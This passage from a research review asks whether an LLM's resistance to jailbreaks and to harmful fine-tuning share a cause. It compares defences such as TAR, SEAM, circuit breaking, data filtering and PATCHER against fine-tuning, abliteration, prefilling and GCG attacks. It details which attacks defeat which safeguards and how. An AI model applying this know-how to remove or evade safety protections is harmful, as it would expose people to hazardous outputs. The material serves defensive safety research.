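The Qwen model initially had no refusals, so all of its safety came from the method under test, and some methods taught refusal better than others. A model that answers plain harmful requests fails both tests, so differences in safety before the attacks can make the two results correlate even if no method adds resistance to either attack.

One of the paper's milder fine-tuning attacks, which used a different training algorithm and did little damage to the safer models, gives a rough idea of how safe each model was to begin with. After this attack, success on AdvBench was 43.8% for TAR and 21.6% for Vaccine, but only 5.2% for ordinary safety training, 2.0% for PATCHER and 0.0% for Booster. TAR and Vaccine were probably less safe before any attack. ICA's success correlates with success after this mild attack at 0.79, almost exactly as strongly as with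 the full attack, so the ICA correlation could reflect little more than starting safety.

Comparing PATCHER with ordinary safety training largely avoids this objection, because the two were about equally safe after the mild attack. PATCHER still cut the success of full fine-tuning attacks by about two-thirds and of GCG jailbreaks by nearly three-quarters. This comparison is better evidence for a link between the two kinds of resistance than the correlation across all five methods.

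The size of the effect is less certain because it depends on the grader. The figures in the table come from Qwen3-Max, a language model that rated each answer. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated answers after the same fine-tuning attack, the attack's success rate was 29.2% with ordinary safety training and 20.5% with PATCHER. That is a reduction of less than a third, compared with about two-thirds when Qwen3-Max was the grader.

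### Changing one ingredient

Methods differ from one another in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what causes a difference in resistance. Adding one technique to a method and testing whether both kinds of resistance change is more informative. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, did this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which made image classifiers more resistant to altered images in the experiments by Zhang, He and colleagues.

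They started with NPO, an unlearning method that treats dangerous text as an example of what not to write. Adding SAM means choosing the weights θ to minimise:

max over δ of forget loss(θ + δ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

The forget loss is low when the model has forgotten the dangerous text, the retain loss is low when it still handles ordinary text well, and λ sets the balance. The weight change δ can be no longer than a small limit ρ. Within that limit, the change that best undoes the forgetting is approximately:

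δ = ρ × gradient / length of gradient

This raises the forget loss by about ρ times the gradient's length. If the gradient is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.1, then δ is (0.06, 0.08) and the loss rises by about 0.5. Training against δ therefore favours weights where the gradient is short, so a small step in any direction restores little of the forgotten knowledge.

Fan and colleagues applied this to Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, and then fine-tuned the resulting model on a few of the texts it was meant to forget. They also tried other ways of flattening the loss, such as randomised smoothing, which replaces the worst weight change with random ones. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where lower is better for the defender.

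| Unlearning method | Before attack | 20 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes | 60 texts, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| NPO with randomised smoothing | 26% | 35% | 58% | 59% |

They then attacked the models with prompts found by a strengthened version of GCG. Much of the knowledge returned in the plain NPO model, but none returned in the versions with SAM or randomised smoothing. All three models scored between 41% and 44% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so damage to general ability probably doesn't explain the difference. Adding either SAM or smoothing increased both kinds of resistance, which is what we would expect under the one-property view if the two have a common cause.

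Fan and colleagues connect the jailbreak result to shallow alignment. Under attack, the plain NPO model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer were close to the original model's. Flattening the loss made these predictions differ more from the original model's, so the unlearning also affected the opening of the answer.

But randomised smoothing also shows that a method can improve resistance to jailbreaks without much improving resistance to fine-tuning. It stopped the prompt attack as completely as SAM did, yet fine-tuning for three passes over 20 texts brought accuracy back to 58%, almost as high as with plain NPO. SAM held accuracy to 41% under the same fine-tuning, a difference that the jailbreak test alone would not reveal.

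SAM also helped RMU much less than it helped NPO. After one pass of fine-tuning on 20 texts, accuracy was 58% with SAM and 61% without it. RMU changes only three of the model's layers, while fine-tuning can change all of them, and Fan and colleagues think this limits the protection. They tested only one kind of jailbreak on one model, so it isn't clear whether SAM's effect on both kinds of resistance would hold for other jailbreaks or models.

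### What a decisive study would need

Before adding more methods, researchers would have to measure jailbreak resistance more reliably. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack and model the same and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The new instructions gave the model a personality, such as being conscientious, and had nothing to do with safety. One attack's success on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% under one of the personalities. The effect of a personality also depended on the attack, as the instruction that added 56 points under the first attack added four under a second and none under a third. Plain harmful requests failed every time, so the instructions changed how well the jailbreaks worked rather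 than whether the model refused in general.

Noise of this kind hides correlations. If errors in the two scores are independent, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models. If two scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.9 between them would appear as 0.57. Errors that affect both scores, such as those from a lenient grader, can instead create a correlation where none exists. Researchers should therefore average each model's jailbreak score over several system prompts and attacks, check the answers with more than one grader, and repeat the defence training to see how much the scores vary by chance.

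A study would need many more methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, it would need about 29 unrelated methods if it measured both scores perfectly, and more than 75 with the reliabilities above. Hossain and colleagues count dozens of published defences against tampering, but many are variations on a few ideas, so they aren't unrelated. Controlled changes to a single method, like the one Fan and colleagues made, may be more practical.

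TamperBench, a test suite by Hossain and colleagues, has several of the other features such a study needs. It tunes each attack separately for each model, limits the loss of general ability, and covers 21 models. But its attacks all tamper with weights or internal representations, so the study would have to add ordinary jailbreak prompts. It would also have to account for how safe each model was before the attack. Before any tampering, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 on StrongREJECT and its base version scored 0.31, so their scores after an attack aren't a fair measure of resistance to it.

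Researchers could avoid the ceiling by measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to reach a given level of harm, instead of how harmful the model is after a fixed amount. For jailbreaks, they could measure how many attempts or how much computation an attacker needs. They should include defences built only against jailbreaks, defences built only against fine-tuning, and unlearning methods built against neither. They should apply all of these to the same starting model, then repeat the comparison on other models, using attacks that no defence trained against.

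## Safety methods that pass one test and fail the other

Correlations across a handful of methods leave much doubt, but one method that clearly resists one kind of attack and not the other can refute the claim that the first kind of resistance implies the second. If the two kinds of resistance are one property, such methods should be rare in either direction. If resistance to fine-tuning implies resistance to jailbreaks, there may be many methods that stop only jailbreaks, but there should be none that stop only fine-tuning attacks.

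### Jailbreak defences after fine-tuning

Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training both did well against jailbreaks when their inventors tested them in 2024.

Tamirisa and colleagues soon tested circuit breaking against an attacker who also has the model's weights. They fine-tuned the protected model in five different ways, then sent it jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection. On average, 84.8% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct after the same fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the two models scored 8.0 and 8.1 out of 10 on a test of conversation, so a difference in general ability doesn't explain the result.

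The researchers made this comparison to show the advantage of their own method, TAR, which ended at 63.9%. Five attacks are also too few to establish that circuit breaking makes a model easier to corrupt. But the success rate was no lower than the ordinary model's, and it should have been lower if any of circuit breaking's protection against jailbreaks had survived the fine-tuning.

*TamperBench* put several jailbreak defences through a harder test in 2026. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters:

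- Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless text, one with LoRA and one updating all the weights.
- Two did the same with harmful examples, and a third used harmful examples in French.
- Three used jailbreak-tuning, which adds jailbreak wording to the harmful training examples so that the model learns to obey when it sees that wording.
- One altered the embeddings of the input and left the weights alone.

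For each fine-tuning attack, they searched 40 configurations under the 10% limit on MMLU-Pro score loss described earlier. They didn't do this search for the embedding attack, because one run took seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run.

At least one attack scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT against each of the 21 models. One form of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak to the fine-tuning, was the strongest attack on 14 of them, but its average score was only slightly higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights (0.84 versus 0.82). In a smaller trial, larger models were no more resistant. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

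Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened and released. The methods were circuit breaking, latent adversarial training, TAR, ReFAT (which trains the model while simulating the removal of its refusal direction) and CRL (which extends circuit breaking by clustering the activations of harmful prompts). After the malicious attacks, the undefended model still refused about 10% of harmful requests. All the hardened models except the TAR one refused between 9% and 13%, so fine-tuning had removed nearly all the extra refusals those four defences provided.

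The evidence is most complete for CRL, because Hossain and colleagues also tested it against a jailbreak. CRL reduced the success rate of the GCG jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 15% to 5%. Against malicious tampering, the released CRL model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.85, the same as the undefended model, and a worst-case score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Under a different automatic grader, CRL showed a small benefit, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

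These jailbreak and tampering figures come from two different CRL models, but that seems unlikely to explain the mismatch. When Hossain and colleagues applied CRL themselves to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average score after malicious attacks was again within 0.04 of the undefended model's. For circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, the evidence of jailbreak resistance still comes mainly from the inventors' tests. In a later, less favourable comparison, GCG succeeded 47.0% of the time against a model with latent adversarial training.

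CRL did help against harmless fine-tuning. The defended model's average score afterwards was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. This fits the finding by Che and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning tends to succeed as an attack on the same models as jailbreak prompts do. A jailbreak defence may therefore protect customers from weakening a model's safety by accident, but do almost nothing to stop someone who is trying to remove it.

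### Fine-tuning defences under repeated attack

The opposite mismatch would be a method that resists fine-tuning but not jailbreaks, but several methods meant to resist fine-tuning have failed when other people tested them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the original attacks on two released models, one protected by RepNoise and the other by TAR.

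Later tests of RepNoise shuffled the attacker's training examples, which the original tests had always presented in the same order, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Later tests of TAR repeated three attacks from the original paper, which had reported that two failed completely and the third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. Each attack was run five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, not far below the 70% that the model scored before unlearning.

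Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a software fault. A library had overridden their random seeds, so they had tested TAR only on data orderings already used to train it. After they fixed this, TAR held up consistently for 500 training steps, but its resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the ordering. In their revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, WMDP-Bio accuracy averaged 35.2% for TAR and 64.9% for RMU, which wasn't designed to resist tampering. TAR therefore provides some resistance to fine-tuning, but it reduces general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack.

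Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. Extremely large gradients made the attacker's loss jump sharply in the first few training steps, and the researchers suspect that the resulting updates broke the model. An attack that avoided these jumps succeeded consistently. TAR, like SpecDef, therefore seems to work partly by making training unstable, so a prompt may still be able to elicit the knowledge from the model.

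The first released version of TAR did well on its developers' fine-tuning tests, but a harmless change of prompt brought back much of the hazardous biology knowledge it was meant to suppress. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, the model did no better than blind guessing in the standard format. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in Llama's normal chat format, as an ordinary user would, and had people or GPT-4o read the written answers. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the data meant to preserve the model's general abilities had contained a lot of biology. When they removed it and retrained the model, the weakness disappeared. The failure resulted from a mistake in the training data, so it is weak evidence about the method itself.

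The corrected model had other problems. It often wrote nonsense when asked harmless questions about biology, and its score on a set of school-level maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology. Compliance rose from 22.2% to 32.2% on SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and from 4.3% to 18.8% on HEx-PHI, a similar test. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training may have made the model forget some of its refusal training. Protecting one area of knowledge against fine-tuning can evidently make a model less safe in others, even without an attack.

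*TamperBench* found a similar result for TAR. The released model's worst-case harmfulness score on StrongREJECT was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, the largest reduction among the five hardened models. After malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only 0.18, while the undefended model and CRL both scored about 0.45. Part of this gap arose because TAR often didn't give the letter answer the test requires, but its score rose only to 0.24 when a language model graded the answers by content. TAR's lower harmfulness may therefore come partly from reduced capability, although its higher refusal rate suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

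Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, mostly with the settings from the original papers, and ran the full set of attacks again. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on two other models. With Booster, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B scored within 0.04 of the undefended models. In an earlier check with a single LoRA attack on Llama 2 7B, however, their version of Booster had lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.18 to 0.03. The base models differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a defence that withstands one configuration of an attack can fail against the most effective of 40.

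### Prefilling and abliteration against TAR and SEAM

If TAR and SEAM mainly obstruct further training, attacks that need no training should get around them. Kuo and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with two such attacks, prefilling and abliteration. They used each defence to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, then measured how often the attacks succeeded on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions.

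The prefilling attack used the same opening for every request. The abliteration attack tried 96 versions of the weight edit, and a request counted as answered if any of the 96 edited models complied. The table also shows results for an attacker limited to one version, picked either at random or for its success on other requests.

| | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration, one random version | Abliteration, one selected version | Abliteration, best of 96 |
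|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | not reported | not reported | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 4% | 58% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 5% | 6% | 26% |

With the full search, abliteration raised the success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. Prefilling raised it by only four percentage points for each, and by seven for the undefended model. Abliteration had 96 attempts and prefilling had one, so these figures don't show that prefilling is a weaker kind of attack. When abliteration was limited to one selected version, it was still very effective against SEAM, but it succeeded 6% of the time against TAR, slightly less often than prefilling.

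The study mainly shows that resistance to weight-space attacks isn't a single property, so resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to another way of changing the same weights. It doesn't show that fine-tuning defences fail against jailbreaks. Abliteration is a weight edit that only someone who holds the weights can make, and the one input-space attack in the table hardly worked on either defence.

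Another experiment in the paper shows this in both directions. Kuo and colleagues compared TAR with ART, the defence mentioned earlier that simulates abliteration during training. This time they used a different grader and a different set of BeaverTails requests, and included a fine-tuning attack.

| | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
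| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning attacks by 26 points and that of abliteration by 16, while ART helped only against abliteration. Each defence worked best against the attack it simulates, and a developer who wanted both kinds of protection had to apply both defences. SEAM gave very little protection against fine-tuning in this test, but the paper reports only how often the attack succeeded. That measure might not capture SEAM's intended effect, which is to ruin the model's other abilities when someone trains it to be harmful.

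It is hard to say how well TAR resists abliteration. The success rate was 26% with one grader and set of requests and 83% with the other. The paper also gives two sets of results for the same 96-version search on two further benchmarks. In one set, abliteration of the TAR model succeeds on 62% of AdvBench requests and 33% of HarmBench requests, and in the other on 68% and 77%. The HarmBench discrepancy matters most. The TAR model complied with 29% of those requests before any attack, so abliteration either made almost no difference or more than doubled the success rate. The BeaverTails figures in the first table and all the figures for SEAM are the same in both sets. TAR had again damaged the model, which scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% for SEAM.

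A clearer failure against an input-space attack occurred on one of the smaller models. On a Qwen model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, SEAM lowered compliance with plain harmful requests from 30% to 1%. Prefilling then raised compliance to 34%, more than the 27% it reached on the undefended model. In this case, SEAM seems to have produced the kind of shallow safety training that Qi, Panda and colleagues described. With TAR on the same model, prefilling raised compliance only from 1% to 2%.

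*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, which describes the same two attacks on the same three benchmarks, concludes that open-weight defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". The Qwen result supports this for SEAM. The results on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model support it less well, because prefilling, the most direct test of shallowness, had little effect there. This may be because the test used a single generic opening. Struppek and colleagues found that prefilling works on some models only when the prefill is tailored to them.

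ART trains a model against abliteration and not against prefilled answers, but on a small Gemma model it also cut the success rate of prefilling from 20% to 5%. Compliance with plain requests fell from 6% to 0%, so prefilling added 14 points without ART and 5 with it. On Llama, ART did nothing against fine-tuning. These results suggest that protection may carry over more easily between two attacks that suppress refusal, like abliteration and prefilling, than between two attacks that change the weights, like abliteration and fine-tuning. The evidence is weak because the prefilling result comes from only one small model.

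Other researchers have begun to test defences in the same way. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that tamper resistance should mean more than surviving harmful fine-tuning, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations much more easily than they can fine-tune it.

### Data filtering against both attacks

TAR, SEAM and the jailbreak defences leave most of the model's harmful knowledge in place, whereas data filtering keeps the model from acquiring it. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained in *Deep Ignorance* are therefore a good test of whether missing knowledge produces resistance to both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks.

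Their filter used a list of keywords about dual-use biology, which another language model had extracted from scientific papers. The strictest version dropped every document with at least two of these terms, removing 8.42% of documents from the main training data and 9.36% from the data for the final phase. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the final phase to a small classifier, which returned many of them to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, and models trained on the filtered data did as well as those trained on unfiltered data on tests unrelated to biology.

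The filtered models resisted two kinds of prompt attack better than the unfiltered model did. One attack placed 16 solved questions before the real one, and the other was a form of GCG. Filtering worked better than circuit breaking against GCG on average, but worse against the solved questions.

Under fine-tuning, the difference between the two methods was much larger. In runs of up to 10,000 steps on biology papers, the filtered models resisted more than ten times longer than models with circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't affect the filtered models' biology scores. The only tampering attack that worked surprisingly well on filtered models altered their activations during multiple-choice questions. It failed when the prompt didn't include the answer options, so the researchers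 suspect that it taught the model to guess better rather than recovering biology knowledge.

Filtering is the strongest evidence so far that one feature of a model can produce both kinds of resistance. A model that lacks the knowledge has little for either a jailbreak or a short fine-tuning run to recover. But resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't permanent. Those steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

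A known weakness of filtering is that a prompt can supply the missing facts. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. The test is easy, because answering from the abstract requires little more than reading comprehension. It doesn't show that a filtered model could combine scattered facts into a plan or give a person much help.

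Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models filled this gap. They then did badly on the questions even when given the abstract, presumably because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of biology text from any source. The combination also resisted the 16 solved examples and the attacks on activations better than filtering alone, and it may have slightly improved resistance to fine-tuning.

Filtering withstands fine-tuning but fails when a prompt contains the filtered-out facts, while circuit breaking stops the model from using those facts but fails under fine-tuning. If resistance to the two attacks were the same property, the method that did better on one test should also have done better on the other.

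A model with both filtering and circuit breaking passes each test separately but fails when an attacker combines the two attacks, which anyone who downloads the weights can try. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, no defence held. The likely explanation is that fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the abstracts then provided the knowledge that filtering had left out. In the notation for the developer's two objectives, low maximums of H(θ, a) and H(t(θ)) don't guarantee a low maximum of H(t(θ), a).

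Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm. Other researchers have filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked versions of one of these models, filtering didn't consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning, and prompts with solved examples still worked. They suggest that filtering helps with precise scientific knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. A model doesn't need such knowledge to be toxic or comply with harmful requests, so it can pick up these tendencies from almost anywhere.

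The biology results come from fairly small models that had no chat training and scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio even without filtering. It is unknown whether filtering would work as well for a much larger model, which might infer missing facts from related ones.

### Results by method

The table gives the main results for each method. Where there are two figures, the one in brackets is for a comparable model without the method. Percentages are attack success rates, except in the row for NPO with SAM, where they are accuracy on WMDP-Bio. "Not tested" means none of these studies tried that attack on that method.

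| Method | Jailbreak prompts and prefilling | Harmful fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 3.1% (32.6%) | 84.8% (72.5%) | Not tested |
| Latent adversarial training | Resisted in its inventors' tests, but GCG later reached 47.0% | About as many refusals as the undefended model | Not tested |
| CRL | GCG: 5% (15%) | StrongREJECT score 0.85 (0.85) | Not tested |
| TAR | Prefilling: 9% (20%); GCG on a smaller model: 67.5% (53.5%) | 50.4% (76.6%) | 26% (85%) or 83% (99%), depending on the test |
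| SEAM | Prefilling: 6% (20%) on Llama, 34% (27%) on Qwen | 73.4% (76.6%) | 73% (85%) or 98% (99%), depending on the test |
| ART | Prefilling: 5% (20%); other jailbreaks not tested | 76.8% (76.6%) | 65% (99%) |
| SpecDef | Same as the original model, by design | Blocks ordinary training, but an expert can undo it | Not tested |
| PATCHER | GCG: 15.0% (53.5%) | 18.2% (56.0%) | Not tested |
| NPO with SAM | GCG recovered no knowledge | 41% (63%) | Not tested |
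| Data filtering | Resists GCG, but not prompts that supply the facts | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Not tested |
| Data filtering and circuit breaking | Resists, even when the prompt supplies the facts | Resists, unless the prompt then supplies the facts | Not tested |

Circuit breaking and CRL stop jailbreaks but fail against fine-tuning, and the same is probably true of latent adversarial training. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore does not imply resistance to fine-tuning. The two can still improve together, as they did under PATCHER and NPO with SAM.

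The table has no equally clear example of a method that resists fine-tuning attacks but fails against jailbreaks. SpecDef's design makes it one, but only against attackers who don't understand the method. Data filtering is an example only if giving the model the filtered facts in a prompt counts as a jailbreak. SEAM failed against prefilling on Qwen, but Kuo and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attack only on Llama, where SEAM barely resisted it. In the comparison with PATCHER, TAR was easier both to jailbreak and to fine-tune than ordinary safety training.

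This pattern would appear if resistance to fine-tuning implied resistance to jailbreaks. It could also appear because few methods resist fine-tuning well enough to provide a counterexample and researchers have hardly looked for one. None of these studies tested SEAM or ART against a suffix search or a multi-turn jailbreak, and Tamirisa and colleagues left defending against both kinds of attack to future work.

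## Do jailbreaks and fine-tuning break safety in the same way inside the model?

Two attacks can succeed equally often and still exploit different weaknesses. To check for this, researchers compare a model's activations with and without an attack, or remove part of the model and see which attacks still work. Some of these studies cover only prompts and others only changes to the weights, so part of the answer depends on comparing results across different models and measures.

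### What jailbreak prompts suppress

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm and then act on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate direction in the activations for each step. The harmfulness direction comes from the activations at the last token of the user's request. The refusal direction comes from those at the tokens just after it, before the answer begins.

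Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these directions to study how jailbreaks work in *HARC*. Like Arditi and colleagues, they computed both directions by averaging and subtracting activations, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers, where a prompt can weaken one signal without affecting the other. The table shows how three successful jailbreaks changed the two signals at layer 27, before the model had written anything.

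| Jailbreak | How it disguises the request | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model an unrestricted persona | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Has a second model reword the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Presents the request as a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR prompts had an even lower harmfulness signal than ordinary harmless requests. Chua and colleagues think this is because PAIR's rewritten requests sound like safety advice or educational material. CodeAttack prompts were similar to harmless ones on both measures.

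In the paper's own data, PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction and still got harmful answers, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal signal while the model processes the prompt. A strong refusal signal evidently isn't enough to make the model refuse. Refusal may require both signals, or it may depend on some of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, which this measurement would miss.

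The harm signal returned once the model began to answer. Over the first 32 tokens, DAN and PAIR produced activations much like those of other harmful answers, and CodeAttack produced a weaker version of the same signal. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, but that this recognition doesn't lead it to refuse. However, they defined the harm signal for answers as the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers, so a high reading may show only that the text is harmful, not that the model recognises the harm.

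The three jailbreaks were also less distinct on Qwen2.5 7B. DAN and PAIR both kept moderate to high levels of both signals, and only CodeAttack again resembled a harmless request. Still, the Llama results show that jailbreaks don't all disable the same step, even in a single model.

### What harmful training and weight edits change

Fine-tuning attacks also vary in how they break safety. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) divided refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful request, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal. They compared fine-tuning on harmful examples with fine-tuning towards an obedient persona. Both attacks disrupted the second and third stages, though to different degrees and by different means. Only training on harmful examples also strongly disrupted recognition.

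Kabir and Tiganj made a broader comparison in April 2026, testing three weight-space attacks on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first was abliteration, and the second was ordinary harmful fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate harmful answers. The third was harmful reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers. Instead, the model writes several answers to each harmful request, a second model scores them for harmfulness, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. All three attacks brought both models close to the maximum harmfulness score of 5 on two sets of requests, so the researchers could ask what else had changed.

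Reinforcement learning changed the model's activations least, and mostly in the later layers. Fine-tuning changed them most, throughout the model, while the effect of abliteration varied between models. These results come from comparing activations in the attacked and original models using two standard measures. One, representational similarity analysis, checks whether prompts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other.

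Fine-tuning also damaged general ability the most. Llama's score on a set of school-level maths problems fell from 76.9% to 2.4% after fine-tuning, and its score on a coding test fell from 68.3% to zero. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 77.5% and 68.9%. But reinforcement learning lowered Llama's score on a test of everyday reasoning from 71.7% to 65.4%, while abliteration left that score almost unchanged at 72.0%. Fine-tuning did much less damage to Qwen, whose maths score fell from 83.8% to 74.6%.

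Kabir and Tiganj then tested whether the attacked models could still recognise harm. They asked each model to rate how clearly a harmful request broke the rules, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable guidance a helpful answer would contain. They read the ratings from the probabilities of the answer options to avoid penalising models that had trouble with the answer format. Models attacked with reinforcement learning gave about the same ratings as the original models, even though they answered the same requests when asked directly. The fine-tuned models' ratings collapsed. Abliteration hardly affected the ratings on Llama but lowered them on Qwen.

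Another test added a reminder to consider whether the request was unsafe before answering it. On Qwen, this lowered the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 after reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 after fine-tuning. Kabir and Tiganj take this as evidence that reinforcement learning leaves the model's awareness of harm in place for a reminder to activate, whereas fine-tuning destroys it. The Llama results don't support this, because the reminder worked about equally well in both cases, lowering the score from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after fine-tuning.

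The damage to the fine-tuned Llama model makes its results hard to interpret. It can no longer do simple maths, and it may rate harmful requests badly for the same reason, without having lost anything specific to safety. The reminder may have lowered its score by confusing it further. The three Llama models were also not equally harmful on every test. On another collection of harmful requests, 66.4% of the answers after reinforcement learning were both compliant and valid, compared with 60.0% after abliteration and 30.9% after fine-tuning.

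Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that some of the difference may come from how they trained the models. The learning rate for fine-tuning was 100 times the rate for reinforcement learning, and larger steps alone can cause more drift. They also ran each attack only once per model. The evidence that these particular models failed in different ways is therefore stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning necessarily does broader damage.

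The clearest sign of different failures came from an attempt to repair the models. For each prompt, Kabir and Tiganj measured how much of the refusal direction v was in the original model's activation, a_original, and in the attacked model's, a_attacked. They then changed the attacked model's activation h to:

h′ = h + λ (a_original − a_attacked) v

If the original amount is 4 and the attacked amount is 1, setting λ to 1 adds 3v, which restores the original amount and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This correction brought back refusals strongly after abliteration, partly after reinforcement learning and hardly at all after fine-tuning. Abliteration had removed a signal that the rest of the model could still use. Reinforcement learning had left much of the signal in place but changed how the model used it, so restoring the signal had a limited effect.

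Reinforcement learning also seems to have taught the models to comply with requests in general. When asked about things that don't exist, the original Llama model made up an answer 16.0% of the time, and the attacked model did so 97.0% of the time. Another 50 steps of training, which rewarded the model for admitting what it couldn't do, reduced that rate to 2.0%. The model still complied with most harmful requests afterwards, so this compliance didn't depend on its general tendency to claim it could do anything.

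Harm detection doesn't clearly separate jailbreaks from weight-space attacks in these results. Under both DAN and harmful reinforcement learning, the model shows signs of having detected harm but complies anyway. Detection is weak under both CodeAttack and harmful fine-tuning, though for different reasons. CodeAttack hides harm that the model would detect in a plain request, whereas the fine-tuned models rated the harmfulness of even plain requests poorly. The effect of a jailbreak also ends with the conversation, while a change to the weights affects every later conversation.

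### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

A more direct comparison is to remove part of a model and then try both kinds of attack on it. Orgad and colleagues did this in April 2026, in the experiment described earlier. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, which made it much worse at writing harmful answers. What this result means depends partly on how they chose those weights.

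They began with harmful answers written by a version of the same model whose refusals they had disabled. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to such an answer, so it is high when the answer is unlikely. Each weight W then gets a score:

score = W × (slope of L with respect to W)

Setting W to zero changes the loss by about minus this score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Removing it raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely. If the slope were +0.2, removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely, so only weights with negative scores are candidates for removal.

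To decide which weights to spare, Orgad and colleagues calculated a second set of scores from everyday instructions. They ignored the sign of these scores because a weight with a large effect on ordinary tasks is worth keeping whether that effect is positive or negative.

Two control experiments suggest that the choice of weights mattered. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, of similar size and from the same parts of the model, had almost no effect. Removing the next weights on the harmful list reduced harmful answers, but by less. The difference was largest when the researchers both disabled refusal and prefilled the answer.

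The paper calls all eight attacks it tests jailbreaks, although three of them change the model's weights: an edit that disables refusal, fine-tuning on harmless data, and fine-tuning on harmful examples. The table gives StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning for the five attacks not covered above. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful requests. A dash means the researchers didn't test the pruned model, either because the original model couldn't read the encoding or because the attack had barely worked on it.

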